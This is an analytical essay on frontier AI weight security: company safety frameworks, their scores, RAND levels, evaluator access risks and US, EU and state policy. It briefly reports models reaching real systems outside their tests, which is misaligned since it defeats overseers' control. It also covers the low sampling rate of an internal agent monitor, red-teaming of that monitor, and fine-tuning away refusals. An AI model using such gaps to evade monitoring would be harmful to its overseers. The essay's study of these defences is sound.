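At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish their plans for managing the most serious risks of their models, and twelve have done so. Researchers usually call these plans frontier safety frameworks. Many of the promises in them are conditional. In Anthropic's example, if a model's knowledge of biology could help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

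Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic redesigned the policy in February 2026. According to AINews, the third version separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the industry, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" sets out the company's security goals. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps that structure.

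An outsider can compare the roadmap with what Anthropic later reports. In April, for example, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals by launching a set of "moonshot" research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. But the company sets these goals and decides when it has met them, and a new research project does not protect anything until it produces a result.

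Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains to Californian and European regulators how it manages serious risks, including how it protects its models against cyberattacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

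Companies also change their promises under pressure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes emergency safeguards that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 and says the next Preparedness Framework will show whether they become permanent.

Phrases such as "acceptable levels" and "sufficiently minimize" do not correspond to any of RAND's security levels. A reader can't tell from them which attackers a company means to stop. Two companies could make the same promise while one prepares for criminals and the other for states.

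### Scoring the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work for SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (the highest possible standard). A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One or two researchers made the first scores, two more reviewed them, and the group published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

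Security belongs to the risk treatment group. The table shows that group next to the overall result.

| Company | Risk treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 20% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 23% | 18% |
| Meta | 20% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 16% |
| Cohere | 12% | 8% |
| Magic | 8% | 11% |
| Naver | 8% | 10% |
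| xAI | 5% | 16% |
| *Median* | *21%* | *18%* |

A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying each other.

The table is a poor guide to security on its own. Risk treatment also covers safeguards against misuse, evidence that a model is safe, and monitoring after release, so a company could score well despite a weak plan for guarding its weights. The overall score is even less informative because risk treatment makes up only a quarter of it.

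Several of the general findings still matter for security. Most companies promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now, so an auditor has nothing to check until a dangerous model exists. Several measure risk relative to what their competitors are doing, so the whole industry could lower its standards without any company breaking a promise. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, although internal auditors are best placed to notice that a safeguard has lapsed.

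Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation its framework had promised. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber skills. A company may also do more in private than it promises in public. Rankings depend on the method too. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, partly because DeepMind uses vaguer wording, whereas AI Lab Watch, which rates a wider range of company behaviour, gave DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that Stelling's employer had helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write the framework that came third.

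Some of the scores, including the highest in the table, are out of date because they are for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

### What is known about their actual security

The Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 relied on two unnamed people. According to Free Press Journal (2026), Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Neither Free Press Journal nor Daily Sabah names the assessors or explains how they reached their grade, which copies of which models they looked at, or when.

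Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, but that defending against states would take more investment. It called this a matter of national security on which companies and governments had to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In ProtoThema's account of the replies, neither company gave its own grade or disputed the one in the newspaper.

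Anthropic had already described part of the problem in August, in its second regular risk report. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of that report, explains that the company designed its current protections against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop those attackers.

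Anthropic's admission about its own security is credible, because a company has little to gain from understating it. Its claim that no rival does better deserves more caution, because Anthropic has a reason to say so and can't inspect OpenAI's or Google's defences any more than other outsiders can.

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level 3". The name is similar to RAND's SL3, but the two levels treat insiders differently. RAND expects an SL3 system to stop an employee who already has significant access, while ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders. If "sophisticated" means an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, the two levels may cover much the same people, since RAND's SL3 insider has few resources. If it means any senior engineer who knows the systems well, ASL-3 falls just below SL3. Anthropic's public description does not make clear which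 meaning is intended.

The company also expects the problem to get harder. According to rud.is, it gives three reasons: new computing sites with uneven security create more places to attack, models are improving faster than defences, and determined rivals have more reason to steal the weights as customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities through ordinary accounts.

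### What an assessor would need to see

When a company invites an assessor to decide whether it has reached SL3, the assessor should first set the scope by naming the model and listing every place where its weights exist, including research clusters, rented cloud servers and any partner's premises.

The next step is to compare the company's claims with evidence. The ten controls on model weights that Anthropic listed in its August report are a good example because they are more specific than most companies' statements. The table groups them by purpose, and its last column lists evidence that an assessor could reasonably request.

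| Purpose | Controls on Anthropic's list | What an assessor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can reach the weights | Approval by two people, hourly login checks for powerful cloud accounts, refusal of sensitive operations from unapproved locations | Everyone on the access list, and an attempt to get a copy with only one approval |
| Weights leave slowly | Limits on outgoing data | The limit compared with the model's size, and an attempt to send out a harmless file as large as the weights |
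| Weights stay in known places | Restrictions on where cloud storage can be, division of the network into separate parts | A register of copies, and a search for others |
| Only approved people, devices and programs get in | Physical security keys, authorised devices, a list of permitted programs | The exceptions, and an attempt to run a program that is not on the list |
| Staff notice a theft | Central monitoring that flags unusual activity | The share of activity it covers, and the time staff took to notice a staged theft |
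| The company screens and watches insiders | None of the ten | Screening records, interviews, and a staged attempt to recruit an employee |

Anthropic may have a programme against insider threats despite the empty row, since the company may have listed only its technical controls. But SL3 depends heavily on such a programme, so an assessor could not award the grade based on this list.

Details can decide whether a control works. Rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitoring of how its own staff and agents use its models read only 0.2 per cent of one kind of internal traffic. "We monitor internal use" would be a true description of that system. But if an employee's AI agent made 100 suspicious requests in that traffic, and the monitor picked requests at random, it would have about an 18 per cent chance of reading any of them (1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 0.18).

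Even good records show only that the company follows its own rules, so the assessor also needs people to attack the defences. RAND's cut-off for a likely infeasible attack is a 20 per cent chance of success. If attacks really succeeded at that rate, 13 independent operations would all fail about 5.5 per cent of the time and 14 about 4.4 per cent, so an assessor who wanted the usual 95 per cent confidence would have to see 14 failures in a row. Operations of the class that SL3 should stop cost up to $1 million each, so the full test could cost $14 million. No assessor is likely to do this, so in practice they would run one or two large exercises, test individual steps more often, and use judgement for the rest. They should say how much of the grade rests on judgement.

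A verdict of "just below SL3" is also vague. It could describe a company that has every technical control but doesn't regularly screen the people who handle the weights, which exposes it to a bribed employee. It could also describe a company that screens its staff carefully but has left a copy of the weights with a supplier whose security is poor, so that anybody who breaks into the supplier could take them. In a useful verdict, the assessor names the requirement the company failed and the kind of attacker who could exploit the failure.

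### Why a company's own account is not enough

A company's honest account of its own security can be wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 of Anthropic's outside contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with its models without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught, so the problem did not appear in the company's logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that Anthropic had published a risk rating of "very low" in the meantime and had to correct it in August. When Anthropic searched the conversations it still had, it found no worrying misuse. This failure concerned misuse, but a lapse in the controls protecting model weights could go unnoticed in the same way if one setting switched off both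 a control and its alarm.

Outsiders sometimes find security problems that a company has missed. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, including one of its most capable. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any model weights, but the route had been open for several weeks. Earlier that year, a researcher from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researcher found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Nobody could have found any of these problems by reading the company's policies.

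Companies also have good reasons to leave things out. A full list of weaknesses in their defences would show attackers how to steal the weights. Anthropic attached caveats to six of its ten controls, but removed the caveats from the public version and did not say which six controls had them. If a reader picks three of the ten controls at random, the chance that none has a hidden caveat is one in 30 (4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8). The earlier report, from February, covers weight security in less than a page of its main text, according to its published contents list.

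Companies can address the problem of redaction by letting someone with no stake in the company read the whole document. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance, can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on whether safeguards work. An outside reviewer is more independent than an internal group, but is still reviewing what the company wrote. Such a review would have missed the problem with the biology filters, because the people who wrote the report did not know about it.

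### The testers' problem

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in December that independent evaluators should have access to companies' internal systems, to check both what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. These jobs require different access. Someone assessing a company's security needs to see a lot of the company (its networks, staff records and suppliers) and very little of the model, while someone testing the model needs the reverse. Both kinds of access would also be useful to a thief.

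Most existing evaluators test models. In their RUSI paper, Hurel and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models secretly pursue goals of their own), Irregular (which tests cyber skills) and AVERI (which works on auditing both safety and security). Such groups try to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to deceive, whether its safeguards survive an attack, and how much it would help a criminal.

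Hurel and colleagues use three tiers, which they take from a paper by Jacob Charnock and others:

| Tier | What the evaluator gets | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Answers to questions, with basic documentation | Basic outside checks and some vulnerabilities |
| AL2, grey-box | Part of the inside, such as the scores behind each token, the model's unedited reasoning, or permission to fine-tune it | Bringing out hidden abilities and finding more vulnerabilities |
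| AL3, white-box | The weights, the architecture, the training data and the company's own findings | The most accurate assessment of risk |

Black-box testing is the safest for the company but can be misleading. Testers can try only a limited number of questions, and their choice of questions affects what they find. Stephen Casper and others, whom Hurel and colleagues cite, argue that testers who see only a model's answers may also misjudge why it gave them. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, for example, a black-box tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to withhold it. A tester with permission to fine-tune the model can train the refusal away and ask again, and only the second result shows what a thief would get from stolen weights.

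Companies differ widely in how much access they give outside evaluators, and no international standard sets a minimum. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise evaluators "sufficient access", but the code does not define "sufficient".

### Rating the risk of each kind of access

The main product of the RUSI work is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. Hurel and colleagues give a high rating if the access is the main means of causing the harm, so that an attacker would find the harm much harder to cause without it. They give a medium rating if the access clearly helps, and a low rating if it contributes only a little. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where they did not consider the harm applicable.

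| Access to | Model theft | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Internals, reading only | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Test results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
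| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A company would use the matrix when an evaluator asks for access. For example, a tester might want to fine-tune away a model's refusals. This counts as changing the model's internals, so the company should first consider the risks of tampering, bypassed safeguards and leftover access. Hurel and colleagues suggest a confined environment for the fine-tuning, a time limit, login details that expire automatically, and an agreement on how the tester will report dangerous findings. The risk of theft is small if the tester works through an interface that never reveals the weights, but the matrix rates a whole category of access at once, so the company has to make that distinction itself.

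The ratings measure how much the access helps an attacker, not how bad the result would be. A "high" rating for bypassing safeguards through ordinary questions represents a very different danger from a "high" rating for stealing the weights. A company that only counted high ratings could spend as much on preventing the first as on preventing the second.

Hurel and colleagues' matrix uses a dash to mark leftover access as not applicable to people who can read a model's internals, which looks like a mistake. A forgotten account that can still read weights months after a test is among the worst things a company could overlook, and they conclude elsewhere in the paper that leftover access makes every kind of threat worse. They describe the matrix as a living document and its ratings as indicative, and this entry would be a good one to revise first.

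The evidence behind the ratings is also thin because, as Hurel and colleagues say, the real examples they give for each harm are not necessarily about evaluators. In one, thieves stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier in August 2025 and used them to take large amounts of data from its customers. This shows that a trusted outside company can be the weak point, as anyone in computer security would expect. The example closest to a leak by an evaluator is the one at Meta, which had shared its model with approved researchers.

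The matrix also has a gap because Hurel and colleagues concentrate on human attackers and human error. A company that followed their list could prepare for a dishonest tester but overlook the risk from the model itself. Incidents in 2026 exposed this gap, when Anthropic and others reported that several models had reached real computer systems outside the test while testers were running them without their cyber safeguards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

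### Who is responsible, and what to share

Hurel and colleagues pair each harm with technical, procedural and contractual measures. Against theft, they suggest protected hardware environments from which nobody can export the weights, logs of each session, security checks on the testers, and a contractual duty to destroy data afterwards. They make the developer responsible for all the technical measures, divide responsibility for nearly everything else between developer and evaluator, and assign nothing to the evaluator alone. This seems an omission, since the evaluator controls its own laptops, staff and passwords, and both parties can easily neglect a shared duty. They do suggest assessing an evaluator's security before giving it access, which partly fills the gap.

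Model weights are safest when outside testers work inside the company's own environment. If a company with SL3 protection sends a copy to a small non-profit, the copy is protected only by the non-profit's ordinary office security. But when testers work in the company's environment, the company controls the tools, sees every test and can change the conditions. Evaluators working this way should at least bring their own test questions and publish the restrictions they worked under.

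A shared testing facility that belonged to neither side might solve part of this problem, but Hurel and colleagues do not propose one. They want the parties to share a vocabulary, security standards and information about incidents, which is cheaper and easier to agree on. If the twelve companies with published frameworks each negotiated security separately with the four evaluators named above, they would need 48 agreements. Under a common standard, each of the 16 organisations would have to prove its compliance only once. A shared facility could save even more work, but it would gather several companies' models in one place, making it one of the most valuable targets in the world.

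### When security gets in the way of testing

The first key recommendation on RUSI's page for the paper is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". Hurel and colleagues do not say what to do when security and evaluation conflict, and such conflicts are easy to find.

An evaluator has to keep the model's answers to prove its findings and let others check them, but a rival could use a large collection of those answers for distillation. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack if they also make the copier's model better at dangerous skills. An evaluator who runs 500 tasks 20 times each has collected that many. Hurel and colleagues recommend a strict contractual ban on logging "distillation-style" data during a test, and a company could read such a ban as covering the evaluator's evidence. A better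 contract would let the evaluator keep the transcripts for a fixed period on a system the company has approved.

To make distillation harder, Anthropic shows users a summary of its recent models' reasoning and rewrites some of the text that its Fable 5 model produces between steps. This has little effect on ordinary customers, but testers looking for signs of deception may need the original wording, because a summary can leave out the sentence that reveals it. Under the RUSI tiers, unedited reasoning requires grey-box access, so such defences make black-box testing less informative and give evaluators a stronger reason to ask for more access.

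The company usually decides these disputes, and it has a stake in the outcome. As with reviews of what its researchers may publish, outsiders can't tell whether a security reason is sincere. The matrix could help if companies had to use it when they refuse a request, naming the harm they fear and explaining why none of the suggested measures would prevent it. The evaluator could then offer another arrangement, such as working on the company's premises or with a smaller set of data. If the company still refused, the evaluator could state in its findings which tests it had been unable to run.

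## What the organisations ask governments to do

If a company turns away an evaluator, the evaluator can only say so in public, but a government can order the company to cooperate or offer it something it wants, such as secret intelligence about who is trying to break in. Think tanks have proposed both approaches.

Most of the proposals come from two documents. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, examined how American industries such as nuclear power and health care enforce security rules, then set out four options for AI without choosing between them. *After Mythos*, a May 2026 IAPS memo by Rosen and Covino, advised the White House after Anthropic had judged its Mythos model's hacking skills too dangerous for public release. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also proposes a security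 baseline for software that the federal government buys.

| Instrument | Who has put it forward | How it would work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat intelligence | Mitch and colleagues; Rosen and Covino | Agencies tell companies who is attacking them and how | Security staff lose time on warnings they cannot use |
| Technical standards | Mitch and colleagues; Rosen and Covino | NIST and industry agree on ways to protect weights | Drafting is slow, and a hasty standard could lock in a poor method |
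| Government red-teaming | Mitch and colleagues | Federal hackers attack a company's defences and report the gaps | Skilled testers are scarce, and the state sees inside a private company |
| High-security data centres | Rosen and Covino; IFP | Agencies write a standard, and industry tries it in a pilot | Expensive buildings and restricted work |
| Conditions on public money or permits | Mitch and colleagues; CSIS; IFP | A company that wants contracts or faster permits meets a standard | Companies that do not want the benefit stay outside |
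| Audit | Mitch and colleagues; Rosen and Covino | Accredited outsiders check the company | Fees, and more people who know its secrets |
| Legal duty | Mitch and colleagues | Congress sets requirements, and a regulator can fine a company or stop its work | The heaviest burden on industry |

### Help that a company can refuse

Mitch and colleagues describe how a government could warn AI companies about an attack. If an intelligence agency learned of phishing emails aimed at the companies, it would write an unclassified summary and give it to one lead agency, which would pass it to the companies' security teams. The teams would search their systems for traces of the attack and report back, even if they found nothing. The lead agency would remove the companies' names and share the results with the intelligence agencies, and the companies that found traces would get more detail.

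This works only if the first summary contains something a security team can use. People the researchers interviewed complained that government information was sometimes irrelevant and that too many agencies acted as contacts. One industry interviewee said officials sent too much technical detail, which companies could often get themselves, and too little analysis to help executives decide how much to spend. A company can budget for SL4 if it learns that a state has made its models a priority target, but a list of suspicious internet addresses helps only the staff on duty that week.

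Government hackers could offer tests that private firms cannot, because they can copy Chinese or Russian methods described in classified reports and spend longer on each test. A team from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, spent eight months assessing one federal agency, while private tests usually last two or three months. Such a team would be the closest thing to a realistic opponent for a company that claims SL4 or SL5. But CISA lost red-team staff in early 2025, and companies may not want officials inside networks that hold customers' data. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with an open exercise in which the company's defenders work alongside the attackers.

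The US government could also help companies screen staff. It could run the full investigation it uses for security clearances, or check names against its databases and tell the company only whether each person passed. Chemical plants once used this kind of name check, which identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. A clearance requires US citizenship, so it would exclude many AI researchers. A name check would probably miss an employee with a clean record who sells secrets to pay off debts.

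### The IAPS memo

Rosen and Covino make ten recommendations. They consider most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals, and see little time to fix this because they think China trails the United States by only seven or eight months.

Their first recommendation deals with theft and sabotage and has three parts:

- The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office within NIST that tests frontier models, would speed up work on technical standards for high-security data centres. Confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware would get priority.
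- The same agencies and industry would run a small pilot site for secure inference to learn whether it works and what it costs.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) would offer AI companies and data centres the kind of help it already gives defence contractors in detecting threats.

The pilot may be the most valuable of these, because neither RAND's levels nor the SL5 draft includes a cost estimate. It would produce real cost figures for running a finished model securely, but not for protecting training and research, where the restrictions would disrupt work much more.

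The other nine recommendations mostly concern the government's own knowledge and staff. Rosen and Covino want the Director of National Intelligence's office to combine information about AI risks, and CAISI to test models that companies use only internally. They also want federal accreditation for outside auditors and a reserve corps of experts with clearances whom the government could call on in an emergency. They ask Congress to give CAISI a legal basis and at least $84 million a year.

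These ten remedies are mild compared with the problem the memo describes. None would by itself oblige a company to protect its weights to a particular standard, and a company that declined the NSA's help would face no penalty. Mild remedies make sense in a memo to the White House, which can carry out most of them without Congress, but they rely on the cooperation of the companies whose security the memo criticises.

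### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues report studying seven sets of security rules, although one of their tables lists eight. In early 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, asking which protections companies found hardest to introduce and where officials could help. Some officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration was taking over, and relatively few interviewees worked at AI companies. The interviews mainly informed the proposals for voluntary help, while the designs for binding rules came from the case studies.

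Nuclear power has the strictest arrangement of the three best-known cases. Nobody can run a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Operators report events that could compromise security, and the commission focuses its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. It can suspend or revoke a licence, and it publishes its penalties. Mitch and colleagues describe no breakdown in this system, but they had no measure of how secure the plants were.

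Chemical plants had more freedom to choose their own security methods. The Department of Homeland Security required plants that held dangerous quantities of certain chemicals to meet 18 standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and each plant wrote a plan for officials to review. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a plant that came under these rules. The flexibility suited a varied industry, but government auditors found that the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. The law behind the programme expired in 2023, so the department can no longer enforce the standards.

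HIPAA, a 1996 law, protects patients' records at more than a million hospitals, insurers and other organisations. At first the government relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When officials began auditing a sample, they found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent while breaches rose sharply. At one point there were only 60 investigators, fewer than one for every 16,000 organisations.

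Other industries have had similar trouble with security standards. Defence contractors certified their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found that some had not set up multi-factor authentication. Some electricity companies ignored their industry's voluntary standards, and Congress made the standards compulsory in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The card-payment industry certified some merchants because the scanning tools had missed serious flaws in their networks.

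From these cases, Mitch and colleagues derive four elements that a compliance regime needs:

1. **Leadership and capacity:** a body with the legal power, money and expertise to run it.
2. **Security requirements:** clear expectations that everyone can know in advance.
3. **Verification:** checks that do not depend on a company's word.
4. **Enforcement:** penalties for failure, or benefits that a company can lose.

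The evidence that all four elements are essential is suggestive but not conclusive, because every regime in the study had each element to some degree. Regimes with a weak element had more trouble getting companies to comply, but there was too little public data to tell which regime led to the best security.

### The four elements applied to an AI company

The strictest of the four options is a hypothetical law that Mitch and colleagues call SAFE-AI. It has nothing to do with MITRE's report of the same name. Suppose a company trains a model using 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under the law, the following would happen:

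1. The company registers the model with a new regulator in the Commerce Department and reports how much computing it used.
2. The regulator places it in the top tier, which starts above 10^26 operations.
3. The company looks for weaknesses in its systems, staff procedures and suppliers, then writes a security plan. The baseline is roughly RAND's SL3, and the plan also has to explain how the company would stop capable states.
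4. The regulator reviews the plan and inspects the company, and government hackers attack its defences.
5. From then on, the company reports serious incidents within 72 hours and sends a risk report every quarter.

If inspectors find a copy of the weights on a poorly protected test server, the company has 30 days to fix a critical failure like this. If it does nothing, fines start at $10 million and can grow by $5 million a day, reaching $310 million after 60 days. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total at 2 per cent of annual revenue, or $400 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The regulator could also stop the company from training or releasing frontier models until it solves the problem.

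**Leadership and capacity** would have to come first, because no American agency has these powers. CAISI tests models only when developers agree. The industry's small size would help a new regulator. With 60 inspectors, the number that health-care investigators once fell to, it could assign five to each of the twelve companies that have published safety frameworks.

The security requirements are only partly ready. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing security frameworks and found that several, including limits on output, have no formal standard. RAND's later list of 262 controls fills part of the gap for SL3. For defence against states, the law would require an outcome, such as preventing sophisticated attackers from reaching the weights. An inspector cannot observe that outcome, so in practice the regulator would judge how convincing the security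 plan was.

The amount of computing used to train a model is also an imperfect way to decide who needs the strictest rules. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. A new model with that ability would then fall into the middle tier, where companies do not have to plan for attacks by states. Lowering the threshold would put more small developers under the strictest rules.

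Verification is the best-designed part. It uses inspections, attacks by government testers and whistleblower reports instead of relying on self-assessment, which failed in health care and defence. Enforcement is weaker than the large fines make it seem. If good security cost a company 3 per cent of its revenue a year and the fine could not exceed 2 per cent, a company that cared only about money would pay the fine. The power to halt training would therefore matter more than the fines.

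The other two binding options would not need Congress to act. In one, AI companies that want federal customers would have an accredited assessor test their security, and an office in the General Services Administration would approve them for a fixed period, such as two years. The required security level would depend on the data, from SL1 to SL3 for personnel records up to SL5 for secret intelligence. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, so at first no model would qualify for the most sensitive work. A similar federal programme for cloud services has been so slow to approve suppliers that some agencies have used unapproved ones.

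In the other option, AI companies would form a consortium that wrote standards, accredited auditors and published which members had passed their audits. The consortium would understand the technology well, but Mitch and colleagues expect its standards to be more lenient because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. They rate the compulsory law highest for security and worst for the burden on industry. They rate purely voluntary cooperation lowest for security, though it imposes little burden.

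### What Washington has done

The federal government has mostly chosen voluntary cooperation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 played down regulation and called for a centre where AI companies could share threat information. It also called for intelligence agencies to give AI risks more attention. The NSA's AI Security Center, which opened in 2023, already gives defence contractors threat intelligence, free security tests and written guidance. NIST has been writing its overlays and trying out quick early drafts of standards, because its usual process may be too slow for AI.

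On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Rosen and O'Brien set out its main provisions in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking skills, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

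Companies are free to ignore the scheme. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any compulsory licence or approval before release. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president writes that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The length of the access period was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days and some people in industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

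The order does little to protect the models themselves. None of the provisions Rosen and O'Brien describe sets a standard for guarding weights, because the order mainly addresses the damage a model could do to other people's software. Early access may add some risk, since every trusted partner has logins that an attacker could steal. Government Executive (2026) reports that a separate presidential memo directs agencies to work with industry on securing the data centres behind frontier AI. The administration has been firmer about its own systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the administration has directed that testing and security measures "shall be implemented" for AI across the national security agencies.

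IAPS researchers found several gaps in the order. It deals only with hacking skills, not with biology or automated AI research. It leaves unclear whether the test will cover models that a company never intends to release. It also gives outside evaluators no apparent role, although government testers may not keep up with the number of new models.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The order also sets no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu wants NIST to publish such criteria and federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money and already have secure facilities. But they work under contracts with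 the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days.

### What the laws require for weights

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that reach further than the federal order.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Duty concerning weights | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
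| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, much as in California | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
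| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under California's SB 53, each company decides how well to protect its weights. A company that promised only to protect them from criminals, and did so, would comply. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards, has them disclose the evidence, and gives officials ways to check it.

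Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers think California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The lack of information is especially clear for weights. Under SB 53, a company has to report unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state copied a model and used it quietly for its own research, the company would not have to tell California. A requirement to report every confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights would be a small burden on companies and would start to provide the missing evidence on how often such thefts happen.

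The EU's code of practice has the most specific text on weights. Companies that sign it name the attackers they intend to stop, and these must include insiders and outsiders not backed by a state. This is close to the class of attacker that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The code also lists measures, such as a register of every place that holds weights, and lets companies substitute others that achieve the same purpose. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download.

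For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, while the maximum California fine for a single violation would be about $1 million. The American state laws may not last. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* connects the June order to a December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws. If both state and European rules remain, companies will have to report similar information in different forms. IAPS has proposed a single reporting standard for risks from models that companies use internally.

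### The case against compulsion

Opponents of binding rules can point out that companies already have a commercial reason to protect assets worth billions, but that reason covers only the company's own loss. If a thief used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would bear most of the harm. Opponents can also point out that AI has had no equivalent of a nuclear accident and that no stolen model is known to have caused a catastrophe. Mitch and colleagues accept that there is little precedent to learn from, and conclude that the right policy depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become. Concern about security extends beyond supporters of regulation. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also describes American AI as insecure against theft and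 sabotage.

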